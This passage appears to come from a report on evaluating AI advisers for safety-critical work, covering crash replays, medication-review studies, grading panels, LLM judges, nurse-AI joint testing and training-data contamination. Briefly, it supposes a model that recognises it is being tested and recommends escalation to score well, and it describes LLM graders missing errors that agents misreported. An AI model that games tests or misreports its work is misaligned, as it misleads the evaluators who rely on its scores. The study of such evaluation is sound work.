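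The responder results are more informative, since the software had to deal with someone else's mistake. They are also more fragile. Some of the avoided crashes were close calls, so a small change in speed or position could have reversed the result. The reconstructions mostly omitted other traffic, and the simulated sensors performed at their typical level, without occasional drops in performance. Each crash had only one reconstruction, except where the timing of a traffic light was unknown. Evaluators can instead use a reconstructed crash as a starting point and vary its details.

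#### Comparison with an attentive driver

The original drivers were an easy standard to beat, because the police had reported many of them as impaired. In a 2022 follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's software with a model of a sober driver who always watches the danger, more consistently than any real person does. They made the comparison on the 16 responder cases in which the software had needed to brake or swerve hard.

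The software avoided 12 of the 16 crashes and the model avoided 10. Counting the crashes that became less severe, the software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% and the model by 84%. The software did better mainly because it reacted sooner. In three of the model's six crashes, the simulated driver had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

The model takes over from Waymo's software only when the danger appears, so it inherits the software's speed and position. This isolates the quality of the reaction, as intended, but the comparison therefore cannot show whether an attentive person would have got into those 16 situations or into different ones. In one case, the inherited speed made the model's result slightly worse than the real crash, because the real driver had been going a little slower.

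#### What the developer's choices mean for the result

Waymo chose the city, the exclusions, the simulator, the method of lining up the vehicles and the model of the attentive driver, and its own staff wrote both papers. That doesn't make the results wrong, and several of the choices made the test harder for Waymo. In the follow-up, for instance, the researchers put the software in the responder's role, which was harder, whenever it was unclear which driver had run a red light. But Scanlon and colleagues say there is no agreed best practice for lining up the vehicles, and readers can't tell how much the 82% would change under another reasonable method. The result is best read as evidence about one version of the software, in these crashes, under Waymo's assumptions. An independent study of the same 91 roles, with its own assumptions, would add more confidence than another study by Waymo.

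A hospital testing an adviser it has already paid for is in a similar position. It can protect itself by deciding how to select incidents, which ones to exclude and how to handle gaps in the records before anyone runs the adviser on a case.

A replay that tests an advisory system also has to include the nurse's response, because the outcome depends on what the nurse does with the advice. Waymo's study did not need to model a human user's response. Scanlon and colleagues note that earlier simulations of driver-assistance features did need a model of the driver, for the same reason.

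Suppose the adviser recommends escalation in 45 of the hospital's 50 reconstructed incidents. It would prevent harm in fewer than 45 if nurses ignored some recommendations or an earlier call didn't always change the outcome. For example, if nurses act on two-thirds of the recommendations, they make 30 calls, and if an earlier call changes the outcome for half of those patients, the adviser prevents harm in 15 incidents. Neither fraction is in the incident records. The hospital can measure how often nurses act by giving them the cases, but it has to rely on expert estimates for the effect of an earlier call.

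### Starting from all patients

Evaluators can avoid many of the biases in incident files by sampling from a whole population of records. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, did this for a system that reviews a patient's prescriptions and recommends changes. Their data covered 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. From a test set of 200,000 patients they selected 300:

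- 100 patients who had met at least one of ten prescribing safety indicators, which are rules for known hazards such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma
- 100 patients who had met none of the indicators but were similar in age, sex, number of prescriptions and contacts with their GP
- 100 random patients who had met none of the indicators, half of whom the system had flagged as needing a change

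A simple random sample would have been cleaner but wasteful. Only 8,326 of the 200,000 patients had met an indicator, so a random sample of 300 would have included about a dozen who had. The study also shows why a selection rule needs testing. The researchers found errors in their code for two of the ten indicators, and only 3,984 patients had met any of the other eight.

Removing 23 patients because of data problems left 277. An experienced clinician reviewed each patient's record with the system's advice, and judged that 206 needed some intervention and 71 did not. The system used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from August 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken. It flagged all 206 patients who needed an intervention and only 12 of the 71 who didn't. But it got everything right, including what the problem was and what to do about it, for just 130 of the 277 patients (47%).

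Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures into five types:

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too confident when information was missing | 51 | Telling a woman to stop the contraceptive pill because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, without checking whether she was still pregnant |
| Applied a guideline without considering the patient | 49 | Restarting every heart drug that a frail 80-year-old had come off nine months before |
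| Misunderstood how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of the same tablet as a duplicate, when the patient needed both to make up the dose |
| Factual error | 25 | Mistaking a heart drug for an opioid |
| Right goal, unsafe route | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

Few of these failures would have reached an incident file. The researchers estimated that following the advice would have caused no harm or only mild harm in about 92% of them, and could have caused severe harm in one. A test set built from reports of serious medication accidents would also have included few patients without a problem, so the researchers would have had little chance to observe false alarms.

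Only 14% of the failures were factual errors, and Normand and colleagues conclude that the model's main weakness was applying its knowledge to the patient. The records may explain part of this, because they contained only coded entries, without the free-text notes where a doctor might have explained why the 80-year-old came off her drugs. The model's instructions also pushed it towards decisive action. With fuller records and different instructions, the same model might have made fewer mistakes of this kind.

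Because the researchers knew how they had chosen each patient, they could estimate results for a more ordinary population. They took the randomly chosen patients and weighted them by how often the system flags such people. After weighting, about 42% of patients needed an intervention, compared with 74% in the full sample, and the system wrongly flagged 8% of those who needed none, compared with 17%. The estimate leaves out the 4% or so of patients who had met an indicator. It also includes no missed problems, but that figure comes from only 44 unflagged patients. If the system missed a problem in one unflagged patient in 20, a sample of 44 would still contain no misses about one time in ten.

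A hospital can't reweight incident reports in this way, because nobody knows how likely a given bad night was to produce a report.

Sampling from the whole population still left the researchers without correct answers. They first tried to get these from the codes that doctors enter after a medication review. Medication changed within three months at a rate of 30.8% where the code indicated a problem and 30.2% where it indicated none, so the codes were useless for this purpose. The researchers then turned to a clinician, who saw the system's advice while judging it. When they reran the system on patients it had not flagged, it flagged them 37% of the time, yet the clinician had agreed with almost 96% of its original assessments of whether a patient needed an intervention. They calculated that, given this inconsistency, agreement should have been no higher than about 88%, and attributed the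 difference to the clinician being influenced by the system's advice. Only clinicians who already had access to the data could take part, so the team could not easily add a second reviewer to judge the patients before seeing the advice.

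## Grading the advice and the decisions people make with it

Someone has to decide what good advice would have been before the adviser can be graded. In the study of prescriptions in Cheshire and Merseyside, one clinician made that decision and graded the system at the same time, with its advice in view, and probably agreed with it too often. The hospital can avoid this by settling its reference answers before it runs the adviser on any cases.

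### Setting a reference answer

Take the 71-year-old at 02:00 again. Five clinicians from other wards each receive the case without the outcome, the adviser's recommendation or one another's opinions. They rate every plausible action from 1 (clearly wrong) to 9 (clearly right), then compare their reasons and rate again. The first round has to be private, because a consultant who speaks first can turn five opinions into one. The second round might look like this:

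| Action at 02:00 | Five ratings | Median | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 | 2 | Unacceptable |
| Take a blood pressure now and decide within 15 minutes | 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | Acceptable |
| Call the doctor | 6, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | Acceptable |
| Call the emergency team | 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 5 | Disputed |

The reference answer is therefore a range of acceptable actions. A nurse passes by either taking the blood pressure or calling the doctor. The clinicians never agreed on whether to call the emergency team, so calling it should not affect the nurse's score.

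The table also shows a gap in the hospital's claim. Advice to carry on is bad here, but it does not meet the claim's definition of a dangerous omission, because the panel would accept something short of escalation. The hospital needs a separate category for such errors before the results come in.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used ratings of this kind on a much larger scale. Its 100 cases came from written questions that doctors had sent to specialists at an academic hospital, without any missing context filled in. A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, with three ratings for each. They marked acceptable alternatives and rated the harm of taking wrong actions and of omitting right ones. On actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate, the raters were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. That figure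 excludes the actions in between, where disagreement is most likely.

Listing the right actions in advance was important because omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors across the AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested. A grader who only looked for mistakes in the advice could easily have missed these omissions. The researchers also scored an imaginary doctor who does nothing. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems.

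#### Weighting the errors

Wu and colleagues gave severe errors more weight than moderate or mild ones. This is sensible, but the choice of weights can decide which system scores better. Suppose that on one test set, system A makes 2 dangerous omissions and 30 needless calls, while system B makes 5 dangerous omissions and 5 needless calls. If an omission counts five times as much as a needless call, system B has the lower error total, 30 against 40. If it counts ten times as much, system A has the lower total, 50 against 55. The hospital should fix the weights in advance and publish the raw counts beside the total.

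#### When the record cannot settle the question

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has AI systems audit past hospital records, and includes cases where the right answer is that nobody can tell. Each of the 750 cases has one of four verdicts: yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, judged by a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. A "no" requires at least two measurements in those 48 hours. A single normal measurement could have missed the peak, so the verdict in that case is "lack of data". If the patient was already on long-term dialysis, the usual thresholds do not apply and the verdict is "medically ambiguous".

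All 16 systems in the study gave definite answers too often. When the reference verdict was one of the two indeterminate ones, they answered yes or no 21% to 55% of the time. They made the opposite mistake, declining to answer a question that the record settled, in 7% to 17% of cases. An overall accuracy score would not show this difference.

When the verdict is "lack of data", the panel must also decide what the nurse should do, because a nurse, unlike an auditor, has to act. If the blood pressure reading is three hours old, the nurse can take a new one. If a blood result is still an hour away, the panel must decide whether waiting for it is acceptable.

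#### Right answers for bad reasons

Chatrath and colleagues also graded how each system reached its verdict. Clinicians wrote lists of required steps and forbidden shortcuts, such as treating the time a doctor ordered a scan as the time it was done. When verdicts counted only if they were correct and used no forbidden shortcut, accuracy fell by 5 to 15 percentage points, and the ranking of the systems changed.

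In one case, a patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had sampled, so the record could neither confirm nor rule out an infection there. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, with a stated confidence of 78% or more. The three that correctly answered "lack of data" completed none of the required steps, so their reports gave a clinician no reason to believe that answer.

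If an adviser explains its advice, graders can apply the same check by tracing each reading it cites to the chart. They can't do this when the adviser displays only a risk score.

### Agreement between graders

If two clinicians grade the same answers differently, part of the adviser's score depends on who did the grading. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases they grade the same way, but this can be high just because most cases are routine. Suppose two clinicians read the same 100 charts and each would escalate ten patients, but only four of those patients are the same. They agree on 88 of the 100 charts, but on only four of the 16 patients whom at least one of them would escalate.

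Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each escalated 10% of patients at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). The clinicians' kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Many published evaluations don't report how well their graders agreed. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a review of health-care studies, found that only 26 of the 94 studies with human graders reported this.

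In the study by Chatrath and colleagues, two clinicians reviewed the same 25 cases and agreed on 80% of the verdicts (kappa 0.69). The reference verdicts, decided by a majority vote of three AI systems, agreed with each clinician more closely (kappas of 0.87 and 0.81) than the clinicians did with each other. This agreement is limited support for the reference verdicts because the clinicians worked from the three systems' reports and did not search the patient's record themselves. They would probably have missed anything that all three systems overlooked.

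Agreement may be low because the graders are careless, because the case is a close call, or because the instructions can be read in two ways. A hospital whose panel is split should read the graders' reasons before it replaces anyone.

### A trainee controller's exam for software

Air traffic control already has a regulated way of grading people, which Carvell, Thomas and colleagues adapted for software in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026). The work is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

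The agents in the study controlled simulated traffic themselves and gave no advice to controllers, so the study did not test decision support. The humans in the paper's title are the instructors who did the grading. Their grading method could be used to grade an advisory system, but the study did not measure how controllers would respond to one.

New trainees at NATS take a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises set in a fictional airspace called Medway. The researchers recreated these exercises and let the agents' developers use them freely. They kept the exam exercises hidden, as the NATS college does with its trainees. They graded the agents on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, but not on radio communication or "human factors", which includes a trainee's attitude and resilience.

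Each agent took three 30-minute exam runs. An instructor watched each run, graded every competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and wrote a report with evidence for each grade. A certified assessor then read the three reports together and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every competency to pass. The exam has no fixed pass mark. An isolated slip is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may.

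#### How well the instructors agreed

To check the grading, the researchers had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 recorded scenarios. The recordings included runs by both human trainees and the agents.

Because the grades have an order, the researchers measured agreement using rankings. Spearman's rho compares how two graders rank the same runs, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relation. It averaged 0.59 across pairs of instructors. Kendall's W measures the agreement of a whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was 0.64. The two results are nearly equivalent, since for seven graders a W of 0.64 implies an average rho of about 0.58. Both were far higher than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. The instructors were about as consistent when grading machines as when grading people.

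Two instructors' rankings can agree even if one marks everyone a grade lower, so Carvell and colleagues also calculated a measure that penalizes such differences. They report that it gave similar results. They call the agreement strong, but with an average of 0.59, two instructors could still easily differ over a borderline run, which is a good reason to let an assessor weigh several written reports.

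#### The simulator check

The agents took their exams in Project Bluebird's simulator, which might have moved aircraft differently from the college's and so removed a conflict that the exercise was meant to contain. To check this, the researchers replayed the instructions from 46 trainee runs in Bluebird's simulator and compared the flight paths with those from the college's. The average horizontal error was at most 0.26 nautical miles in any of the three exercises, while the rules require aircraft at similar heights to stay 5 miles apart. In the worst exercise, 92.1% of aircraft stayed within the researchers' limits, which were half the required separation. The researchers checked the remaining aircraft by hand for conflicts that had appeared or disappeared.

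#### The results and the retest

One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews. The other, Falcon, uses optimization to search for efficient flight paths. Both took the exam in January 2025, and a revised Hawk took it again in August.

| Exam | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
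| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Hawk still failed on safety, although the assessor wrote that it kept the aircraft apart throughout. An automated count of aircraft that came too close would have given it a perfect score. But controllers learn to give instructions that remain safe if the wind changes or a pilot responds late. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six occasions when Hawk had not ensured that aircraft would stay apart under such conditions.

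The written reports also helped the developers. In January the assessor criticized Hawk for missing the heights at which aircraft should leave the sector and for planning only a short way ahead. The developers worked on both, and in August the assessor found both satisfactory.

It therefore matters whether Hawk was given the same exercises in both exams. Carvell and colleagues don't say outright, but they refer to "the 3 summative exercises used to assess the agents", which suggests that it was. If so, the developers had read detailed accounts of how Hawk failed on those exercises, and the August exam was no longer hidden from them as a test set should be. Hawk may have become a better controller in general, but results on new exercises would have been much better evidence of that.

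### Language models as graders

Having seven instructors watch half-hour recordings is expensive, so evaluators increasingly use language models to grade instead. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors to test how well this works.

She started with 193 correct runs in which an AI agent, or a script, had carried out a task in a simulated hospital record, such as checking a patient's magnesium and ordering a replacement. She then made 416 faulty copies, each with a single error. The eight types of error included the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, a skipped laboratory check and a misreported value. Six language models graded the correct and the faulty runs separately. Her main measure is the share of faulty runs that a model flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags. A grader that flags everything scores 0,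 and a perfect one scores 1.

How much the graders could see made an enormous difference:

| What the grader saw | Score when the error left the final answer unchanged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 39% |
| Also the replies from the hospital record | 0.81 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 6% |

When the graders saw only the final answer, they could not tell a run with a skipped check from a proper one, because the answers were identical. They still flagged more than half of the correct runs. Showing them the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made them worse at catching misreported values, possibly because a fluent explanation makes a wrong number look right.

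Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch even when graders could see everything, and a majority of the six graders caught only 35% of them. In nine of 40 sampled runs that graders had wrongly passed, the grader noted in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record. Although MedGemma is tuned for medicine, it missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, and the other five models missed none.

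The language models and a rule-based checker had complementary strengths. The checker caught every skipped laboratory check but none of the wrong codes for tests, drugs or referrals. It caught 71% of all errors, a majority of the language models caught 87%, and the two methods together caught 97%.

That last figure can't establish how often the checker would flag sound work, because Ghafouri chose the correct runs partly on the basis that they passed the checker. She also planted only one error at a time, in short tasks, and her graders were open-weight models well behind the strongest available ones. Stronger models may do better, but they too would have no basis for a judgment if they saw only a final answer.

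A language model may also end up grading itself. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, GPT-5.5 cast one of the three votes on the reference verdicts, graded the systems' reasoning and came first in accuracy among the systems tested. Chatrath and colleagues point out that its vote changed nothing in the 556 cases where all three voters agreed. That vote could matter in the 183 cases that split two to one, and the top systems were less than a percentage point apart.

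In the same study, five models graded every run against the clinicians' lists and disagreed on about 16% of the criteria. They disagreed most on criteria that an expert audit had separately found too vague, so disagreement between automated graders can help identify vague criteria. The hospital could sensibly use rules to check whatever rules can check, give language models the full chart to grade the rest, and have clinicians grade a random sample as well as every case where the automated graders disagree.

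### Testing the nurse and the adviser together

To judge what the nurse does with the advice, the hospital needs to compare the nurse alone, the adviser alone and the nurse with the adviser, and to make the comparison separately for good, mediocre and misleading advice. With invented results, it might look like this:

| Quality of the advice | Share of decisions | Nurse alone correct | Adviser alone correct | Nurse with adviser correct |
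|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85% | 80% | 100% | 94% |
| Mediocre | 10% | 70% | 50% | 68% |
| Misleading | 5% | 85% | 0% | 40% |
| All decisions | 100% | 79% | 90% | 89% |

The adviser improves the nurse's decisions by ten percentage points on average, but in the misleading cases she does 45 points worse than she would alone. If those are the cases in which patients die, the hospital may be worse off with the adviser, and neither the average nor a test of the adviser alone would show it.

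#### The Ohio State study

Morey, Rayo and Woods found a similar pattern with a method they call Joint Activity Testing. Their paper, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 (Ohio State University, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025). Its requirements are to evaluate people and AI together, and to do so over the whole range from strong to weak AI performance.

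The 450 students and 12 nurses always had a display of each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and they judged the ten intensive-care cases under four conditions:

- no AI
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Morey and colleagues report percentage changes in the gap between participants' concern for emergency patients and their concern for other patients. Suppose that without AI a nurse rates her concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 3 for the others, a gap of 4 points. The study's best result with accurate predictions, an improvement of 67%, would widen the gap to 6.7 points. Its worst result with misleading predictions, a fall of 120%, would change the gap to −0.8, meaning she would be slightly more concerned about the patients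 who were not in danger.

The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses found easy without it. When they saw its misleading predictions, the nurses got those cases wrong too. Further analysis suggested that they were still trying to make the decisions themselves but could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong.

The annotations were meant to help with this but had little effect when nurses also saw a prediction. According to Ohio State University, the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". A less dominant display might have produced a different result, so the study is evidence about the display as well as the nurses.

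The study is unusually large for the laboratory, where most projects have had 20 to 30 participants. But most of the participants were undergraduates who took part through a course, and the 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether professionals respond differently. The study also used only ten patients. Adding participants makes the averages for those ten more precise, but it can't show how nurses would respond to a different kind of patient.

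#### When two judges are better than one

A simple formula shows why the ability to spot bad advice matters so much. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, writes the error rate of the pair as

R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − P)

where R is how often the nurse follows the advice, A is the adviser's accuracy and P is her own accuracy when she decides for herself. This is a weighted average of the adviser's error rate and the nurse's. If the adviser is wrong 10% of the time and the nurse 21%, the pair will be wrong somewhere between 10% and 21% of the time, however much or little she relies on it.

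The pair can do better than either member alone only if the formula's assumption is false, which happens when the nurse follows good advice more often than bad. A joint test should therefore measure how often she follows good advice and how often she follows bad advice, instead of a single "acceptance rate", which is of little use.

Tajima also uses a simpler version of the model to estimate that an adviser must be about 89% accurate before a novice on a complex task makes errors less than 10% of the time. The hospital shouldn't adopt this number. It is based on the assumption that a nurse who overrules the adviser is always right, and on reliance data from members of the public predicting the outcomes of speed dates. Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrative.

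#### Advice that physicians left unused

Wu and colleagues found that physicians under-relied on AI. They had 101 physicians write treatment plans for six cases each, two with conventional resources only, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. They randomly assigned the cases to these conditions. The physicians did better with access to AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone.

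This was partly because the physicians often left out the AI's valuable recommendations. If they had included these, the combined plans would have beaten both the physicians' plans and the AI's. That result is an upper limit because it assumes that physicians can pick out the valuable recommendations without accepting any bad ones. When physicians used the AI, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average.

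Some physicians with access to AI never used it, and those who did showed a larger advantage than the whole group with access. The result for users alone is weaker evidence, since physicians who chose to use the AI may have differed in other ways. The result for everyone with access is also more relevant to the hospital, which can install an adviser but can't make every nurse read its advice.

Researchers disagree about whether experience protects people from bad advice. Tajima cites a study in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds with AI recommendations. Those with longer work experience were less susceptible to wrong ones. Morey and colleagues write that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. The hospital's claim covers temporary staff on night shifts, so the hospital should test some of them rather than assume that results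 from its senior nurses apply.

### How reliance changes with use

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* describes an experiment for an undergraduate thesis that put 113 people in a similar position.

Participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 25 warning indicators and under two minutes to decide whether to launch a first strike. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the supposed AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

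| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI with no obvious failure in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI with one obvious failure in the first four crises | 9.1% |

The percentages fit groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, which would make the main result a difference between 11 launches and three or four. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and the experiment used only one crisis. Tao also notes that it had no group with a human adviser. A human adviser might have swayed people just as easily, in which case the effect is not specific to machines.

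Even so, one visible failure was enough to remove the effect, which matters for the design of joint tests. An evaluator will find users wary for the rest of the session if a misleading case comes early, and trusting if it comes last. The same nurses could show both attitudes at different times, so a test should vary the order of cases and report results by position.

A nurse will also use the adviser for months, and her behaviour may change. She may come to trust it too much, grow tired of its alarms or learn where it tends to go wrong. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects. Suppose that in the twelfth week of a trial, four groups of nurses make the following shares of correct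 decisions:

| Group | Correct in week 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had the adviser | 70% |
| Receives it for the first time in week 12 | 80% |
| Has had it since week 1 | 76% |
| Had it until week 11, then lost it | 65% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 10 points, from 70% to 80%. The habituation effect is a loss of 4 points, from 80% to 76%, as the nurses get used to the adviser. Together they make up the global effect, a gain of 6 points. The skilling effect is a loss of 5 points, from 70% to 65%, when nurses who have relied on the adviser work without it. On a night when the computers are down, they would do worse than if they had never had it.

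Wang and Baiocchi propose separating these effects with a trial in which some people always have the algorithm, some never do, and the others start or stop using it at different times. The more common approach is to show a nurse the advice on some cases and hide it on others. This can mislead because advice seen minutes earlier may affect the nurse's decisions on the cases without it. The studies by Wu and colleagues and by Morey and colleagues both had people switch between conditions within a short series of cases, so neither can show the effects of months of use. Wang and Baiocchi demonstrate the bias with simulated data, and its size among real nurses is still unknown.

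### Realism, cost and sample size

A nurse who reads test cases at a quiet desk has more time to question the advice than she would on the ward. According to the US health research agency AHRQ, automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, is a particular risk under time pressure or a heavy workload. A desk test may therefore understate the problem. Tao notes that people may be more careful when the danger is real, so the test could also overstate the problem.

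Morey and colleagues acknowledge that Joint Activity Testing is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that it takes considerable planning and expertise. A full simulation with actors, alarms and interruptions would be more realistic but would cost even more, so the hospital could run fewer cases. The NATS exam, which emphasized realism and close observation, produced detailed findings about each agent from only 90 minutes of traffic.

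The hospital could start by running the adviser alone on several hundred cases, which takes little work once the panel has set the reference answers. It could then reserve the nurses' time for the cases where their response is hardest to predict. If 30 nurses each judge 20 cases at ten minutes a case, the test takes 100 hours of their time. If six of each nurse's cases include a misleading recommendation, the test yields 180 decisions about bad advice. These should come from a pool of perhaps 60 cases, with three nurses on each, because 30 nurses on the same six cases would reveal little about other situations. A smaller group could repeat some of the cases in a realistic simulation to check whether noise and interruptions change the result.

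Six misleading recommendations in 20 is also far more than a good adviser would give on the ward, so the nurses may become suspicious, as Tao's participants did after a single failure. Making bad advice as rare in the test as it is in use would solve this, but if the adviser misleads once in 100 decisions, collecting the same 180 decisions about bad advice would take 3,000 hours.

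## Prior knowledge of the test events in systems and developers

The hospital's test cases measure judgement only if the adviser has to work out what to do. If its training data included an account of the night in question, or its developers adjusted it after reading the incident report, it may recommend the right action without using judgement. Prior exposure is any knowledge of a test event that the system or its developers had before the test. It tends to raise scores, but the hospital can't subtract the effect because its size is unknown.

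### Routes of prior exposure

The best-known source of prior knowledge is training data, which for language models can include investigation reports, news articles and medical case reports. The journal cases in Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO, for example, appeared in print with their diagnoses. A supplier that trains a model on hospital records can create the same problem on a small scale if one of a patient's visits goes into the training data and another into the test set. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 154,834 emergency visits, avoided this by keeping all of a patient's visits on the same side of the split.

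A system with live search can look up the incident report during the test, even if it hasn't memorized it. Chen, Lin and Xu (2026) show how easy this can be in *INS-ActBench*, a benchmark of actuarial exam questions. They entered three distinctive 13-word passages from each of several hundred questions into Google. For about 7% of the questions, the official exam page or document came up in the first ten results for at least one passage. People who sat a sample of the test had to use offline computers. Switching off search is harder to justify for an adviser that nurses will use with search on. Evaluators could instead let the adviser search a copy of its sources saved before the incident, and read the log of its queries afterwards.

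Developers also read about accidents. Suppose the supplier hears about the 71-year-old with the leaking bowel and adds a rule that recommends escalation whenever a patient's pulse passes 100 on the second night after bowel surgery. The adviser would then pass the test case even if most of the rule's alarms on the ward were false. Searching the training data would not reveal the rule, so the hospital has to ask the supplier which incidents its staff knew about and what they changed as a result.

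Developers can learn about hidden cases even without reading them. If the evaluators report a score for every new version, the developers will keep the changes that raise it. They learn more from detailed comments, such as those the developers of the air traffic agent Hawk received between its two exams.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested, even if it knows nothing about the event. If most cases in the test set are incidents, a model that recommends escalation whenever a case looks like a test would score very well.

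### Why famous accidents are the worst affected

A famous accident appears in training data many times, through the official report, news coverage, textbooks, lectures and arguments on internet forums. Most of these accounts also state what people should have done. A near miss recorded only in one hospital's files has none of this coverage. Famous accidents are also the ones developers are most likely to have in mind when they design a system.

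Removing names, dates and places may not hide a well-known event, because the remaining facts can identify it. An anonymous version of the 1983 Soviet false alarm might describe a new satellite system that reports five missiles from a nuclear-armed rival while ground radar shows nothing. Anyone who knows the story of Stanislav Petrov will recognize it, and a language model may too. The evaluators can't remove the number of missiles, because the decision depends on it. Petrov doubted that a real attack would begin with so few.

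Anonymizing a case can also remove useful information. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), a study of financial forecasting, cites research on company earnings calls in which the harm from losing information along with the identifying details outweighed the benefit of reducing bias. A comparable loss in a hospital case would be deleting the name of a rare drug that explains the patient's slow pulse.

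Hiding labels sometimes makes test data harder for a model to recognize. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the passenger list of the *Titanic* and found that their accuracy fell substantially when codes replaced the column names and categories. But a row about one passenger contains little that is recognizable without its labels, whereas an account of an accident can still be recognized from its sequence of events.

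### Looking for traces of exposure

Contamination is an overlap between training data and test data. In *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025), Williams, Aleti and colleagues reviewed 177 conference papers reporting experiments with language models. Only 58 mentioned contamination as a threat to their results, and three addressed it specifically. The share that mentioned it rose from 19% in 2023 to 42% in 2025. Williams and colleagues recommend combining several countermeasures, because none can eliminate the risk when the training data are unavailable.

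#### Asking a model to finish the text

A model that has memorized a document may be able to continue it word for word. Li, Guo and colleagues tested for this kind of memorization with 200 radiology reports from MIMIC-IV, the hospital database behind their benchmark. They cut each report halfway through its findings and asked three models to continue it. They compared each continuation with the real remainder and, as a control, with a random report from the same collection. They needed the control because radiologists use many stock phrases, which a model can produce without having been trained on the report.

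| Model | Average longest match with the real text | Average longest match with a random report | Exact ten-token matches with the real text | Exact ten-token matches with a random report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-550B | 2.9 tokens | 1.6 tokens | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.2 tokens | 1.3 tokens | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.2 tokens | 1.7 tokens | 3.2% | 0% |

The longest match was 12 tokens (words or pieces of words), which could still be a standard phrase. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that this is too little to establish memorization, but enough that they can't rule out prior exposure for the two commercial models. They describe the samples for those models as small. Neither 6.3% nor 3.2% of 200 reports is a whole number. If the percentages are shares of reports, they would fit two of 32 and one of 31, so all of this evidence might come from three reports.

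Even with a result of zero, a model may have learned how a case ended without being able to recite the report, and no test that relies only on the model's answers can exclude that. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore looked for other signs that memory had affected the diagnostic scores. Memory should have helped most with diagnoses that the patient's record did not state, but the general-purpose models found only 9% to 31% of these, which is a fairly good argument against such an effect. They also point out that Nemotron, which produced no exact matches, was not the weakest system in the study. This is less persuasive, because Nemotron scored lowest on the main measure among the three models they had probed.

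#### Comparing questions by how easy they are to find

Chen and colleagues used their Google searches to divide a sample of questions into those that were easy to find online and the rest. If models had memorized the questions, they should have done better on the ones that were easy to find. The researchers also showed each model a question without its answer options and asked it to reconstruct them. They then compared questions from exams held in May 2026, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training, with older ones.

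| Model | Accuracy: easy to find minus the rest | Reconstructing the options: easy to find minus the rest | Accuracy: May 2026 minus earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +2.8 points | +2.1 points | +1.3 points |
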